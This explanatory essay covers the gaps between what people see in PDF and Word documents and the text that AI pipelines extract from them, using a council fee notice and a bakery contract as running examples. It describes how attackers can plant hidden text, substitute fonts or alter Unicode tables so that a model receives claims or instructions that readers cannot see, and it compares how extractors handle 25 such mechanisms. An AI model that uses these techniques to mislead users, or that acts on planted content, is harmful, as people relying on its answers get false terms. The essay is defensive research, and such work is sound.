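# Differences between what people see in a document and what AI systems read from it

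## How a document reaches a person and a language model

A document file stores data that software can turn into a page. A person who opens the file sees that page on a screen. An AI system that summarises the file or answers questions about it usually works from text that a program has extracted from the same data and split into small units for a language model. The two versions mostly agree. A representation gap is any difference between what a person perceives in the displayed document and what the AI system receives from the same file or web address. These gaps occur by accident in ordinary office documents, and people can also create them on purpose.

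Suppose a council publishes a one-page PDF notice about its garden waste service. The yearly fee has risen from £40 to £52, so the clerk who updated the notice crossed out £40 and typed £52 after it.

### From the file to a person

A resident opens the notice in a browser or a PDF viewer. The program turns the file into a page the resident can see, a step called rendering. To do this, it follows instructions in the file that specify which letter shapes to draw, their position, font and size, and where to draw lines.

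A reader who sees £40 crossed out and replaced with £52 knows that people cross out what no longer applies. She sees £52 as the only valid price, probably without noticing that she has inferred it. No words on the page told her that the £40 had lapsed. Authors often rely on formatting to convey meaning like this. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of 6,462 Word files of policies and procedures.

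A blind resident may instead use a screen reader, which speaks text recovered from the file, so her version of the notice may be closer to the AI system's than to her neighbour's. PDF had a way of recovering text long before language models, and AI systems later adopted it. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, trace it to accessibility, search, and copying and pasting.

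### From the file to a model

Engineers call the whole chain between a file or address and the model an ingestion pipeline. It starts with fetching. A user uploads the notice, or an assistant downloads it from the council's website. (A web server can already make a difference here by sending the assistant another file than the one it sends to a browser, a practice known as cloaking.)

The next step is extraction, which recovers text from the file so that software can process it. A program called an extractor or parser collects the character codes in the file, works out which letters and digits they stand for, and writes them out as a string. In a PDF, drawing the page and extracting its text are separate processes. A strike-through is just a thin line across the middle of some characters. Because the line has no character code, a plain extractor skips it and returns something like "Garden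 waste, yearly fee: £40 £52", without showing which fee was crossed out.

*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for parsers, illustrates the problem with almost the same case, a struck-out $49.99 beside a new price of $39.99. The paper warns that an AI agent working from text without the strikethrough may take both prices as valid and quote the old one. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. They also have a commercial interest, since their company sells LlamaParse, the parser that ranks first in their benchmark.

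The loss of the strike-through line itself is easier to establish. Zhao and colleagues ran plain text extraction on the 27 strike-through cases in that benchmark, and it found the struck words in 21 but recovered the strike in none. pymupdf4llm, which converts PDFs for language models, recovered the strike in 19. Software can therefore recover the strike from the file, but whether the model receives it depends on which extractor someone chose.

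Word files instead store a strike-through as a property of the characters, so a converter can copy it without interpreting a drawn line. But text extraction can still mishandle tracked changes, Word's built-in record of edits. Across 28 recorded revisions, Zhao and colleagues found that plain text extraction lost the value altogether in 16 and returned only the superseded value in 3. If the council's clerk had used tracked changes, a model might have received only the £40.

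The fee notice is a clear example but probably a rare one. Only 8 of the 6,462 Word files had a struck-out value with its replacement beside it. In the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues, removing the strike marks made no measurable difference to the answers. I would give that result little weight, because the task was to list the requirements an author had singled out for attention, and nobody strikes out a sentence to draw attention to it. Their only test of which of two values is in force had about a dozen items, which they acknowledge is too few to support a claim.

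After extraction, software usually cleans the text by dropping repeated headers and page numbers and evening out the spacing. It may also strip markup, which can remove information that the extractor preserved. For example, an extractor might put tildes around the £40, a common plain-text sign for struck-out words, and a cleaning step that strips markup would then delete the tildes and keep the £40.

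Long documents also need splitting into chunks. These have a fixed maximum size, and neighbouring chunks usually overlap so that a sentence at the boundary keeps its context. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens per chunk with an overlap of 400. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of one.) The fee notice fits in a single chunk, but in a hundred-page schedule of charges, a heading such as "Fees that no longer apply" could easily end up in a different chunk from some of the fees beneath it.

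Some systems then add retrieval, a search that finds the chunks relevant to a question and passes only those to the model. It is most useful for large files and collections. The search can match keywords, and it can also compare meanings. To compare meanings, software turns the question and each chunk into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the passages have similar meanings. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks, "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares no keyword with the question but scores 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but only 28% on meaning.

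When a resident asks what the brown bin costs, the search finds the right chunk of the garden waste notice even if the notice never mentions a brown bin. But the search runs over extracted text, so it can return the right line with the wrong fee in it, and it cannot find anything the extractor left out.

Tokenisation is the last step before the model. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. These numbers go into the model in one long sequence, together with the user's question and any instructions from the developer. This sequence is the model input. If it contains only text, the model has to work out the current figure from "£40 £52", whereas the resident could see which one was current. The model may well answer £52, since the second and higher figure is a reasonable guess, but it may also answer £40 or give both.

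### Text, page images or both

Many systems now send the model a picture of each page as well as the text. According to *PDF support*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the system converts each page of a PDF into an image and sends the model both the image and the extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for models that accept images, as does Google's *Document understanding* for Gemini. A model given both receives the string "£40 £52" and a picture showing a line through the £40. It has what it needs to answer correctly, although it may not use the picture.

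Much of what a model receives from a document depends on details that the user has no reason to think about. If the clerk had published the notice as a Word file, the same OpenAI interface would have extracted only the text. Google warns that its models process formats such as HTML as plain text and lose anything that appears only when the file is rendered. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, one of the interfaces falls back to text alone unless the developer has switched on citations, so without that setting the model cannot see that a price has been crossed out.

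A scanned notice is stored as a photograph of the page and may contain no text, so software must recover the words by optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies characters from their shapes in an image. Some parsers apply OCR to ordinary PDFs too. In a test on a single PDF, OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* found that most open-source parsers returned text that was invisible on the page, while some cloud parsers did not. Its author guesses that those cloud parsers turn the page into an image first.

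Pipelines extract text partly to save money. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF on Bedrock uses about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 with page images, and both cost and processing time rise with the number of tokens. Text extraction does not always save money, though. Google counts a page as 258 tokens and, for its Gemini 3 models, does not charge for text embedded in the PDF. Pipelines also extract text for speed, because a simple extractor is ordinary code and doesn't need to call a model.

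Search is the more persistent reason for extracting text. Keyword search needs words, and the common kind of retrieval needs text to embed. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a product scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, lists parsing images inside documents among the features not yet supported. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier parsers mostly had to make PDFs searchable for people or extract set fields from familiar forms. Losing a strike-through does little harm when a person will open the page anyway, but it matters more when an answer is based on the extracted text and nobody checks the page.

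Liu and Ming note that document assistants do not ordinarily show users the extracted text beside the page, although developers can often inspect it. This makes mistakes hard to diagnose. A resident who hears "£40" from an assistant and then sees a different figure in the notice will assume that the model made an error or invented the £40, but the model may have accurately repeated the text it received. The pipeline gives no warning because it successfully found the file, extracted the words and passed them on.

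### Injected instructions and plain errors

Much of the public discussion of hidden text in documents concerns indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in outside content that an AI system will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. The model receives these instructions in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request and may follow them.

An attacker can use a representation gap for such an attack by putting instructions in text that the extractor returns but the page does not show, which reaches the model without alerting the person. Injected instructions can also be in plain view, where there is no gap. A gap can also cause harm without any injected instructions, as in the council's notice, which contains no command and involves no attacker but can still leave a resident with the wrong fee.

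Someone can deliberately make a model read something different from what people see without using commands. In their experiments, Liu and Ming planted ordinary claims that could answer a question or appear in a summary, with no instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in documents will not protect it from a false price, since the price is what the user asked it to find.

### Where the two routes part

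Even when a person and an AI system have the same file, what they read can differ, and the difference can arise at three points. The first is extraction, where the line was dropped from the notice. An extractor can omit content that the page shows, return content that the page hides, or change the order of the words.

Differences can also arise in characters and tokens, even when the extractor works perfectly, because characters that look the same to a person can have different codes. The Latin letter "a", for example, looks the same as a Cyrillic letter. If the Cyrillic letter replaced the "a" in "waste", perhaps through careless copying, the resident would see no difference, but a keyword search for "waste" could miss the notice and the tokeniser would produce different tokens. Some characters are invisible, and OneOffTech saw parsers turn a few of these into ordinary spaces, which split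 words.

The third place is image reading. Using a picture of the page does not remove the problem, because OCR can misread a digit, especially one with a line through it. A model that takes images receives a resized copy of the page. Google scales large pages down to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels, and OpenAI lets developers choose low or high detail. A hairline that is clear on the resident's screen may be faint in the copy, so the model can read both prices correctly and still miss the line through one of them.

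## What counts as a difference that matters

Most differences between a page and its extracted text are harmless. For example, dropping a page number or rejoining a word split by a line break doesn't change any answers drawn from the text. Liu and Ming propose a definition that separates these differences from misleading ones by comparing the claims a person can see with the claims in the extracted text. Under this definition, a change of characters matters only if it changes what a reader would take the document to assert.

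### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming write V(D) for the set of claims a person can see in a document D, and X_e(D) for the set of claims an extractor e produces from it. The subscript is needed because two extractors can get different claims from the same file. Extraction is sound if X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if X_e(D) includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

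A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the outcome, which in the experiments was either the facts a summary should contain or the answer to a question. The same two conditions apply one step later, to the output M(D, q) that the whole pipeline gives in response to a request q.

The council's garden waste notice fails the soundness test. The page supports only one claim about the current fee, that it is £52, but the extracted string "£40 £52" also supports the claim that it is £40. The extractor added no words and lost none, so counting words would not reveal the error. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test in which Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Textract processed an infographic. Both recovered most of the text but scored only 0.174 and 0.000 for formatting (headings, bold and italics).

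### Three failures in one contract

Suppose a bakery rents an oven under a one-page contract. The bakery pays £300 a month and must insure the oven, and either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice. The bakery's owner reads the page and signs it. Months later, she asks an AI assistant about the contract, and the assistant works from extracted text.

| Failure | On the page | In the extracted text | Her question | The assistant's answer |
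|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | No exit fee | "An exit fee of £1,500 applies" | What will it cost me to leave? | £1,500 |
| Contradiction | 30 days' notice | 90 days' notice | How much notice must I give? | 90 days |
| Omission | The bakery must insure the oven | No mention of insurance | What must I do besides pay? | Nothing |

The injected fee makes the extraction unsound, and the missing insurance clause makes it incomplete. The wrong notice period makes it both, because a false claim replaces the true one in the extracted text.

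A small omission can also produce a contradiction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), a paper on Office files, describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with "not" in a floating text box positioned between "is" and "valid". A person reads that the contract is not valid. Two common extraction methods leave out the box, and a third, the converter Docling, puts "not" after the end of the paragraph, where it no longer negates anything.

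Whether a loss is material depends on the question. The missing insurance clause doesn't matter to someone who asks about notice. But many systems extract and index a document long before anyone asks about it, when nobody can know which claims will matter. Liu and Ming could decide in advance which losses were material because they wrote the questions and knew the right answers. A company that indexes ten thousand contracts can't do that, so it is safest to treat nearly every claim as one that somebody may need.

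Checking claims one at a time can also miss a loss that matters. Suppose the contract gives its end date in one clause and its start date and length in another. If an extractor loses one of these clauses, the owner can still work out when the contract ends, but if it loses both, she can't. It is safer to compare the answer that the whole extracted text supports with the answer that the whole page supports.

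### A faithful answer to the wrong text

An owner who hears "90 days" and then finds 30 on the page will probably say the assistant hallucinated. Researchers use that word for at least two kinds of error: factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material the model was working from. In an example of a faithfulness error from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary claims the regulator rejected it.

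*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes faithfulness errors as content that contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the input context. The "90 days" answer is not such an error, because the input context does contain 90 days. The model found the notice period in its input and reported it accurately, as its user wanted, but it still misreported the contract.

Contradiction, injection and omission can happen in the model as well as in extraction. The categories in *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, include contradicting the input, adding baseless information and omitting details that the task requires. These errors arise after extraction, between the model's input and its answer, but they look the same as extraction errors, so a user can't tell from the answer alone which step went wrong.

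A broader definition of hallucination would cover the "90 days" answer too. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every use of the word assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view function that determines what the model can observe, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if any of its claims is false under that reference world and policy, whether or not the model had access to the correct information. One of their examples is a model that names the wrong Nobel laureate when answering from memory.

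The "90 days" answer is a hallucination if the reference is the page, but not if it is the extracted text. The paper's example of summarising a news article assumes that the model can see the complete source article. That is a reasonable simplification for defining a term, but it fails when there is a representation gap.

How to fix such an error matters more than what to call it. If the page says 30 days but the extracted text says 90, a fact-checking tool that compares answers with the extracted text will approve "90 days". Methods that keep a model closer to its context would, if anything, make it repeat the wrong figure more consistently. To find the source of the error, someone could give the extracted text to a careful reader who has never seen the page. If the reader also answers 90 days, the error came from the text, and if the reader finds 30 days there, it came from the model.

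As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gap from each test document, left the visible story and the prompt unchanged, and sent the documents to seven commercial services. No model produced the planted claim or answer in 1,260 runs. So the models were not inventing these answers, and Liu and Ming call them "faithful readers of the wrong extracted span".

A false statement in plain view is a different problem. If the contract wrongly describes the oven as the most efficient on the market, the owner and the model receive the same claim, so V(D) and X_e(D) agree. Liu and Ming exclude visible injected instructions from their study for this reason. Visible falsehoods can do a lot of damage, but the owner can see and dispute them.

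Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misjudges them. For example, a model might read 30 as 90 in a picture of the contract with faint noise added. The model received the same picture as the owner but processed it wrongly, whereas in a representation gap the model receives different content and may process it correctly. For images, representation gaps and processing mistakes can be hard to tell apart. A model may miss the stroke through a price because shrinking the picture erased it, which is a representation gap, or because it overlooked a stroke that survived, which is a processing mistake.

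### Hidden text with a good reason

A rule that treated all hidden text as suspect would remove a lot of useful material. The clearest example is image descriptions, which authors write for blind readers and screen readers speak in place of the picture. Suppose the contract includes a diagram that shows the oven as 90 cm wide. A description that gives the same width adds words to the extracted text but no new claim, because a sighted person can get the width from the diagram. If the description gave 80 cm instead, it would contradict the diagram.

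A description can also add something true that the picture doesn't show, such as the oven's model number. On a strict reading, this makes the extraction unsound for anyone who asks about the model number, even though the author had an honest reason to include it. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that rebuilds document pages in HTML, avoids the problem by ignoring invisible, transparent and extremely small text when it scores a page, partly to stop accessibility placeholders from counting as content. This makes sense for judging how closely a copy looks like the original, but an assistant that followed the same rule would discard the descriptions that blind users rely on.

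Scanned documents often have a layer of hidden text, which OCR software places behind the picture of the page so that people can search and copy the words. If the OCR is accurate, the layer adds no claims, however much text it contains. Bad OCR can cause all three failures without anyone intending it. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined PDFs that the US Justice Department released in December 2025 from its files on Jeffrey Epstein. In one file that news outlets had picked up, he found no extractable text except garbled OCR output and the reference number on each page. An assistant working from that text would miss or misreport whatever a person can still read on the scan.

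V(D) should include whatever a person can reach with a document's ordinary controls, such as scrolling, clicking or turning pages, and exclude text that no control reveals. For example, a help page may show only a list of questions, with each answer collapsed until the reader clicks, while the extracted text may contain all the answers. It would be odd to call this extraction unsound, because the reader can see any answer with one click.

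Fine print belongs in V(D) for the same reason. Suppose the insurance clause is in small grey type at the foot of the contract and the owner never reads it. An assistant that mentions the clause reports the page accurately and helps her. If V(D) contained only what people read, every thorough summary would be unsound. But type can be too small to read, and Liu and Ming treat text of near-zero size as hidden. Their definition gives no cut-off between small and hidden, so anyone who applies it has to choose one.

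### Words under a black box

Failed redactions are harder to classify because the hidden words are genuine. Proper redaction removes the sensitive words from the file. Drawing a black box over them hides them on the page but leaves them available to a text extractor. The PDF Association (2026), the industry's trade body, released a video in February 2026 explaining that hiding content in a PDF does not redact it.

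In a prominent case two months earlier, social media users found that they could copy blacked-out passages from a court filing in the Justice Department's online Epstein library and paste them into a new document. In *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, Cohen reported that CNN had verified faulty redactions in at least one document. He traced the error to the Virgin Islands attorney general's office, which had posted the filing in 2021. The filing became an exhibit in a related case in 2022, and the Justice Department later reposted that entire docket with the error still in it.

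Cohen found that the fault appeared to affect only a tiny number of the documents online. Wyatt, the PDF Association's chief technology officer, identified two older court exhibits with black boxes over live text, which he blamed on the Justice Department's past procedures. He said the department had correctly redacted the 4,085 PDFs in its main release of 19 December. He had examined only a small random selection, so his claim about the rest is an inference, though a plausible one.

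Under Liu and Ming's definition, extracting covered words is a soundness failure, because X_e(D) then contains claims that nobody can see on the page. An opaque shape over text is one of the 25 mechanisms they tested, and nine of the ten programs that both draw pages and extract text returned the covered words. The harm differs from that of the injected exit fee, which is false and misleads the bakery's owner. The covered passages in the court filing are what the lawyers wrote, and extracting them exposes information that the redaction should have protected. An assistant could include such a passage in a summary for someone who had no idea it was there. What an assistant reports in a soundness failure may therefore still be an accurate record of what the author wrote.

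### Which person V(D) refers to

Even sighted readers don't always see the same page, although Liu and Ming define V(D) as if everyone did. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* writes the human view as H_R(f), where f is the file and R is the renderer, the program that draws it. Different programs may put the floating "not" in different places, so two people could open the same Word file, read it correctly, and disagree about whether the contract is valid. The paper proposes rendering the file with more than one program, having a vision-language model read each version, and flagging any disagreement as ambiguous.

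Liu and Ming inspected their test documents in ten programs and kept a document only if the planted claim was visible in none of them. This is a cautious choice for testing injection. It is less helpful for omission, where the problem is a claim that some people can see and others can't. Such cases are common on the web because a page may drop a sidebar when viewed on a phone, along with any delivery charge listed there. A PDF usually keeps its layout on a small screen.

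Screen-reader users pose a deeper problem because they hear the file's text and its image descriptions. Suppose the bakery's owner is blind, and the file's text gives 90 days where the page shows 30. Her screen reader and the assistant both read 90, so she has no reason to suspect a discrepancy, while the supplier's sighted manager sees 30. The definition would miss this difference if V(D) covered only what she hears, and it would treat the image descriptions she needs as intrusions if V(D) covered only what the manager sees. She may also get a worse version of the document to begin with. None of the PDFs in Wyatt's study had tags, the structural labels that accessibility standards for PDF require.

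It seems better to keep a separate V(D) for each kind of reader. An AI system's reading is clearly faulty if it adds a claim that no reader can perceive or omits one that every reader can. If the readers' versions contradict each other, software should flag the document whichever version the assistant follows. Otherwise, anyone could make a false claim legitimate by putting it in an image description, where some readers would hear it. For most purposes, the main reference should still be the page as a sighted person sees it, because that is the version most people read, sign and argue about.

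### Equal versions or declared differences

The strictest rule would require the claims an AI system extracts from a document to be the same as the claims people see in it. Nobody would have to predict which claims will be material, because all of them would have to match. The bakery's owner could rely on reading the page, even without knowing that extractors exist. A looser rule would give attackers a place to put false claims in every kind of difference it permitted.

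But requiring strict equality would also remove the oven's model number from the image description, even though the number is accurate and useful. The rule can't be applied when two renderers display the page differently, because there is no single page for the text to match. The PDF standard doesn't require equality, and a system that rejected every file with a mismatch would reject many legitimate ones.

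The alternative is to allow differences that the pipeline flags. Liu and Ming lean this way, asking only that a pipeline specify which differences are legitimate and block unaudited changes. The extracted text could carry labels such as "struck out", "image description" or "covered by a black box". In the council's case, "£40 (struck out) £52" would give a model enough information to answer correctly.

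Such labels have to be added early. In *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out that the problem lies in the relation between what the user sees and what the parser extracts, which a single string of text can't fully express. Once software flattens a PDF into plain text, the position of the words and how the file drew them may be lost, along with the evidence that the words were never visible.

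Declarations can be false. PDF has a feature for specifying what text a passage represents, originally to help with accessibility and copying. Liu and Ming tested files in which the declared text differed from the words on the page. A model can use a label such as "image description" to identify where a claim came from, but someone still has to check whether the picture supports the claim.

The case for requiring the two versions to match is strongest where both give a value for the same thing, such as a price, a date or the word "not". If the text gives a notice period of 90 days and the page shows 30, the difference doesn't help blind readers. A pipeline that finds such a conflict should stop or warn the user. Where only one version contains the material, declaring it is enough, provided that something checks it against the page. The bakery's assistant could then give the oven's model number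 and explain that it came from an image description. If it couldn't read the diagram, it could say so, and the owner would know to look at the page herself.

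## PDF files, where drawing and text extraction follow separate paths

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. LlamaIndex's *Why Reading PDFs is Hard*, an explainer from the company that sells LlamaParse, traces this to PostScript, a language Adobe created in 1982 to tell printers what to draw and where. PDF followed in 1993 and also describes a page as shapes at fixed positions. Adobe wanted a document to look the same on every computer, which a file can achieve without recording which letters the shapes represent. Many files record this badly or not at all.

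### How a code becomes a shape and a letter

*Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) examines a one-page file that Allison made in Word with the text "Hello World!". To draw the H, the file sets a position, selects a font and gives the character code 33. That code normally stands for an exclamation mark, but this font stores the shape of an H under it, so the viewer draws an H. Such renumbering is common because programs that create PDFs often embed only the characters a document uses and give them arbitrary numbers.

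To recover the letter, an extractor needs a separate table that maps each code to a Unicode character. The PDF standard calls this table ToUnicode, and in Allison's file it maps 33 to H. A viewer doesn't need the table to draw the page, and an ordinary extractor doesn't use the shapes. An error in the table therefore changes the extracted text but not the page, so proofreading the page won't reveal it.

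Firefox draws a PDF page and then lays transparent text over it so that people can select and search the words, according to Mozilla Hacks, a blog for web developers. Users can compare the two by copying something from the page, such as a fee, and pasting it elsewhere. The pasted text comes from the transparent layer and sometimes differs from what the page shows.

Some visible words have no character codes. Allison notes that only OCR can recover lettering drawn as outlines without a font, just as with a scan. Without OCR, a heading drawn this way is missing from the extracted text, even though a reader can see it clearly.

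Even with the right letters, an extractor must infer where words begin and end. Some programs leave a gap on the page without storing a space, so the extractor compares the gap with the widths of the letters to decide whether it is a space. A wrong guess can produce "helloworld" or "H ello world". LlamaIndex points out that no rule works in every case, because typesetting software also shifts individual letters to make a line look better.

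### What happens when the table is missing

Liu and Ming describe a fallback order with three steps:

1. The extractor looks for the Unicode table and uses it if there is one.
2. Without a table, it turns to the font's encoding, which gives each code the name of a glyph, such as "A" or "eacute" for é. It then looks up the name in Adobe's list of glyph names.
3. Without names, it treats the raw code as if it were a Unicode number.

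In Allison's file, the first step gives H. An extractor that had to use the raw code would return an exclamation mark.

The evidence gets weaker at each step. The table gives the letter directly, a glyph name is a label that somebody gave to a shape, and a raw code may be an arbitrary number. Allison explains that when a font is missing from the file, software typically uses whatever fonts are on the computer, so the same extractor can return different text from the same file on two machines.

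Programs also differ on the order. In *PDFBOX-5790*, an Apache PDFBox bug report, a user describes a file whose page shows "BCD". The extractor from Poppler, another open-source project, returned "BCD", but PDFBox returned "abc". The user thought that PDFBox was following the standard and the other programs were not. If this one person's reading of one file is correct, PDFBox followed the standard and still extracted the wrong text.

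Apryse's *Extracting garbled text* warns that some files have a garbled encoding and others an incorrect Unicode table, so an extractor that relies on either can produce errors. Apryse changed its own approach in one release after customers asked for text closer to Acrobat's. After that update, a business could have extracted different text from some of the contracts it had already indexed, even though the files hadn't changed.

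Even a correct table can cause problems. *CMaps*, part of the documentation for the Python library pypdf, gives an example that maps one code to a single character for a joined "ff". A simple keyword search for "off" will miss the word unless a later step splits that character into two letters.

### Four kinds of conflict

Liu and Ming sort their 25 mechanisms, which they call extraction gaps, into four families.

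In the family they call semantic override, the file declares text that differs from what it draws. An accessibility feature lets an author declare replacement text for a passage, which helps when the first letter of a chapter is artwork, for example. In the bakery's contract, the visible "30 days" could have "90 days" as its replacement text, and an extractor that uses the feature would return "90 days". The Unicode table can create the same conflict one character at a time. If it mapped the council's 5 to a 6, an extractor relying on the table would read the £52 fee as £62, and every other 5 in that font as a 6.

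Hidden text is the most familiar kind of mismatch. The file contains words that the viewer either doesn't draw or draws where or how nobody can see them. They may be transparent, too small to read, beyond the edge of the page, the same colour as the background, or underneath a picture. The failed redactions in the Epstein court filing are another example. Allison lists several forms of hidden text among the ordinary surprises of text extraction and notes that they can be accidental.

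An extractor can't simply discard everything invisible, because the hidden OCR layer in a scanned document may be the only text it can get.

The third kind of conflict is in reading order, where every word is visible and correct but the sequence changes. Liu and Ming use a grid with A and B in the top row, C and D in the middle, and E and F at the bottom. A person reads across and gets A, B, C, D, E, F. The file draws the left column first, so an extractor that follows the file's order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. If the left column listed three bins and the right column their prices, the extracted text would list all the bins before the prices, and a model would have to match each price to its bin.

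Sorting the words by position would fix this grid but could break other pages. If an extractor reads straight across a two-column newspaper article, it joins each line of the left column to an unrelated line on the right. According to Apache PDFBox's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program follows the file's order by default, but a developer can switch on sorting from left to right and top to bottom. Neither setting suits both pages, so software has to detect whether a page is a price list or an article to choose correctly.

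The last family involves fonts with missing or incomplete information about their letters. The page looks normal because the shapes are intact, but the extractor has to use a less reliable source for the text. In one test file, the page shows "ABC", but the glyph names attached to the three shapes spell "CAB". Liu and Ming ran the file through PDF loaders for LangChain, a framework for building AI applications. The PyMuPDF loader returned "CAB", the PDFMiner loader returned "ABC", the pypdf loader returned the glyph names themselves, and the OpenDataLoader loader returned nothing. A check that only counted characters would miss the error in "CAB", since it has the same letters as "ABC". In another file, some extractors read the codes in pairs and turned plain English letters into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

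Filters that look for hidden text can't detect differences caused by reading order or fonts, because the file contains only the text shown on the page. They also miss replacement text, even though it adds a second version of the words to the file.

### Plagiarism checkers and search engines

People exploited these conflicts well before language models. In *Plagiarism software can be beaten by simple tech tricks*, Fearn (2011) reported for Times Higher Education that James Heather, a computing lecturer at the University of Surrey, had found that students could alter a PDF so that Turnitin would miss copied work. Turnitin detects plagiarism by comparing extracted text with other sources. Heather concluded that only OCR could reliably establish that the extracted text matched the printed page, because OCR starts from what a human marker sees.

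In the best-known demonstration, *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used fonts whose shapes did not match their letters, so that a page displayed one text while the file contained another. They targeted three kinds of service that relied on extracted text without checking it against the page.

One was the software that matches conference papers to reviewers by comparing vocabulary. The researchers rebuilt the system used by INFOCOM, a networking conference, with 114 reviewers from a security conference and 2,094 of their papers. By changing the words that software extracts from the PDF, an author could steer a paper towards a chosen reviewer, who would see only the normal version. The researchers also took ten published papers and aimed for Turnitin similarity scores between 5% and 15%, because a score of zero would have looked suspicious.

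For the third test, Markwood and colleagues submitted five masked papers to search engines. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed the underlying text, so a search could lead to a page that displayed something unrelated. Google also indexed the papers, but the researchers recorded the attack on it as a failure. These results are from 2017, and the services may behave differently now.

Besides the fonts, the PDF format's reputation made the attack effective. Markwood and colleagues observe that most people can't edit a PDF with ordinary software, which gives the document an air of integrity. But even if nobody has altered the page since its author finished it, the underlying text may never have matched what the page shows.

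### Searching the standard for gaps

*PDF Mirage* explored one mechanism in depth. Liu and Ming searched the format systematically to find out how many there were. They began with the Arlington PDF Model, the PDF Association's machine-readable version of the standard's rules. A language model went through the rules and proposed places where two reasonable programs might behave differently. The researchers treated these proposals as hypotheses and generated test files to check them.

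This produced 532 groups of tests, each with several variants of a file. The researchers ran the files through the open-source PDF programs in their study and kept a group if at least two programs drew visibly different pages or extracted different text, ignoring differences in spacing. That left 154 groups. The extracted text differed in 72 of them, and such differences can reach a language model that works from text.

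Disagreement between two extractors doesn't prove that either differs from the page, and several groups often had the same cause. Liu and Ming therefore merged the 72 groups by cause and made one representative file for each cause. They confirmed a gap only if the page had a stable visible reading and an extractor returned something else. This left the final 25 gaps, 14 of which had no direct counterpart in the earlier attacks they surveyed. They don't claim to have found every gap.

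### Results from sixteen programs

Liu and Ming then tested the 25 files on 16 processing stacks, meaning programs or chains of programs that handle PDFs. Ten of these can both draw a page and extract its text, so the researchers compared the text each program extracted with the page it drew. Any mismatch therefore arose within one program, not from a person and an AI system using different software. The other six, including pypdf and LlamaParse, only had to output text.

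Every gap appeared in at least one stack, partly because the researchers had selected gaps that produced divergent text in some of the same programs. The variation between programs is more informative. Among the ten that draw pages as well as extract text, Adobe Acrobat exposed the fewest gaps, 9 of 25, and Pdfium, the engine behind Chrome's PDF viewer, exposed the most, 22. Firefox's PDF.js exposed 15. The text-only stacks ranged from 10 for LlamaParse to 20 for pypdf.

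Adding up the individual results by family gives the following picture. Each test is one gap on one program.

| Family | Gaps | Exposed in the ten programs that draw and extract | Exposed in the six text-only stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement text and altered Unicode tables | 3 | 17 of 30 tests (57%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Hidden text | 11 | 92 of 110 (84%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| Reading order | 3 | 14 of 30 (47%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
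| Missing letter information | 8 | 35 of 80 (44%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

Hidden text is the gap that most often ends up in the extracted text, because an extractor includes it just by reading the character codes and ignoring how they are drawn. It also accounts for 11 of the 25 gaps, so a program that filtered hidden text well would get a good total even if it handled the other 14 badly.

The top row combines two different results. An altered Unicode table misled seven of the ten drawing programs and all six text-only stacks. Replacement text misled five of the drawing programs and none of the text-only stacks, which ignore it. Ignoring it protects them from a false "90 days", but they also miss the correct text when an honest author has used the feature to explain artwork.

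A program can score low without extracting text accurately. Liu and Ming counted a gap as exposed only when a program returned the planted text or some other predictable wrong text. They recorded a crash or an empty result as a different kind of failure. Acrobat failed this way on several of the font files, so its score of 9 partly reflects text it didn't extract. The scores also don't measure how often these gaps occur in ordinary documents, or what a model does with the wrong text.

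### Drift without an attacker

Ordinary files contain some of the same faults. The best-documented case is in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a test by DAISY, an organisation that works on accessible publishing. The testers planned to use the text stored in the PDF of a Canadian public inquiry's 317-page final report as the correct version when judging other tools. About one word in thirty differed from what Google's Gemini had read from the page, and most of the mistakes were in the PDF's text.

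The PDF's Unicode table mapped some capital letters to lowercase ones. The page shows "COVID" and "SUV", but the extracted text has "COvID" and "SUv". The testers found about 175 such errors. MuPDF, a second extraction tool, returned the same errors, while tools that read the page as an image got the words right. The extracted text also contained roughly 478 words with a stray hyphen from a line break, and a few words that ran together, such as "MassCasualtyCommission".

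A language model will probably understand "COvID", so few of these errors are likely to matter. But the same kind of fault in a digit would produce a wrong number that looks plausible. The inquiry report had accessibility tags, but DAISY points out that a screen reader would still read out the faulty text. Damage to a file can have similar effects. *REPDF* (2026), a forensic paper on repairing PDFs, notes that corrupted fonts or Unicode tables can lead to wrong glyphs or unsearchable text.

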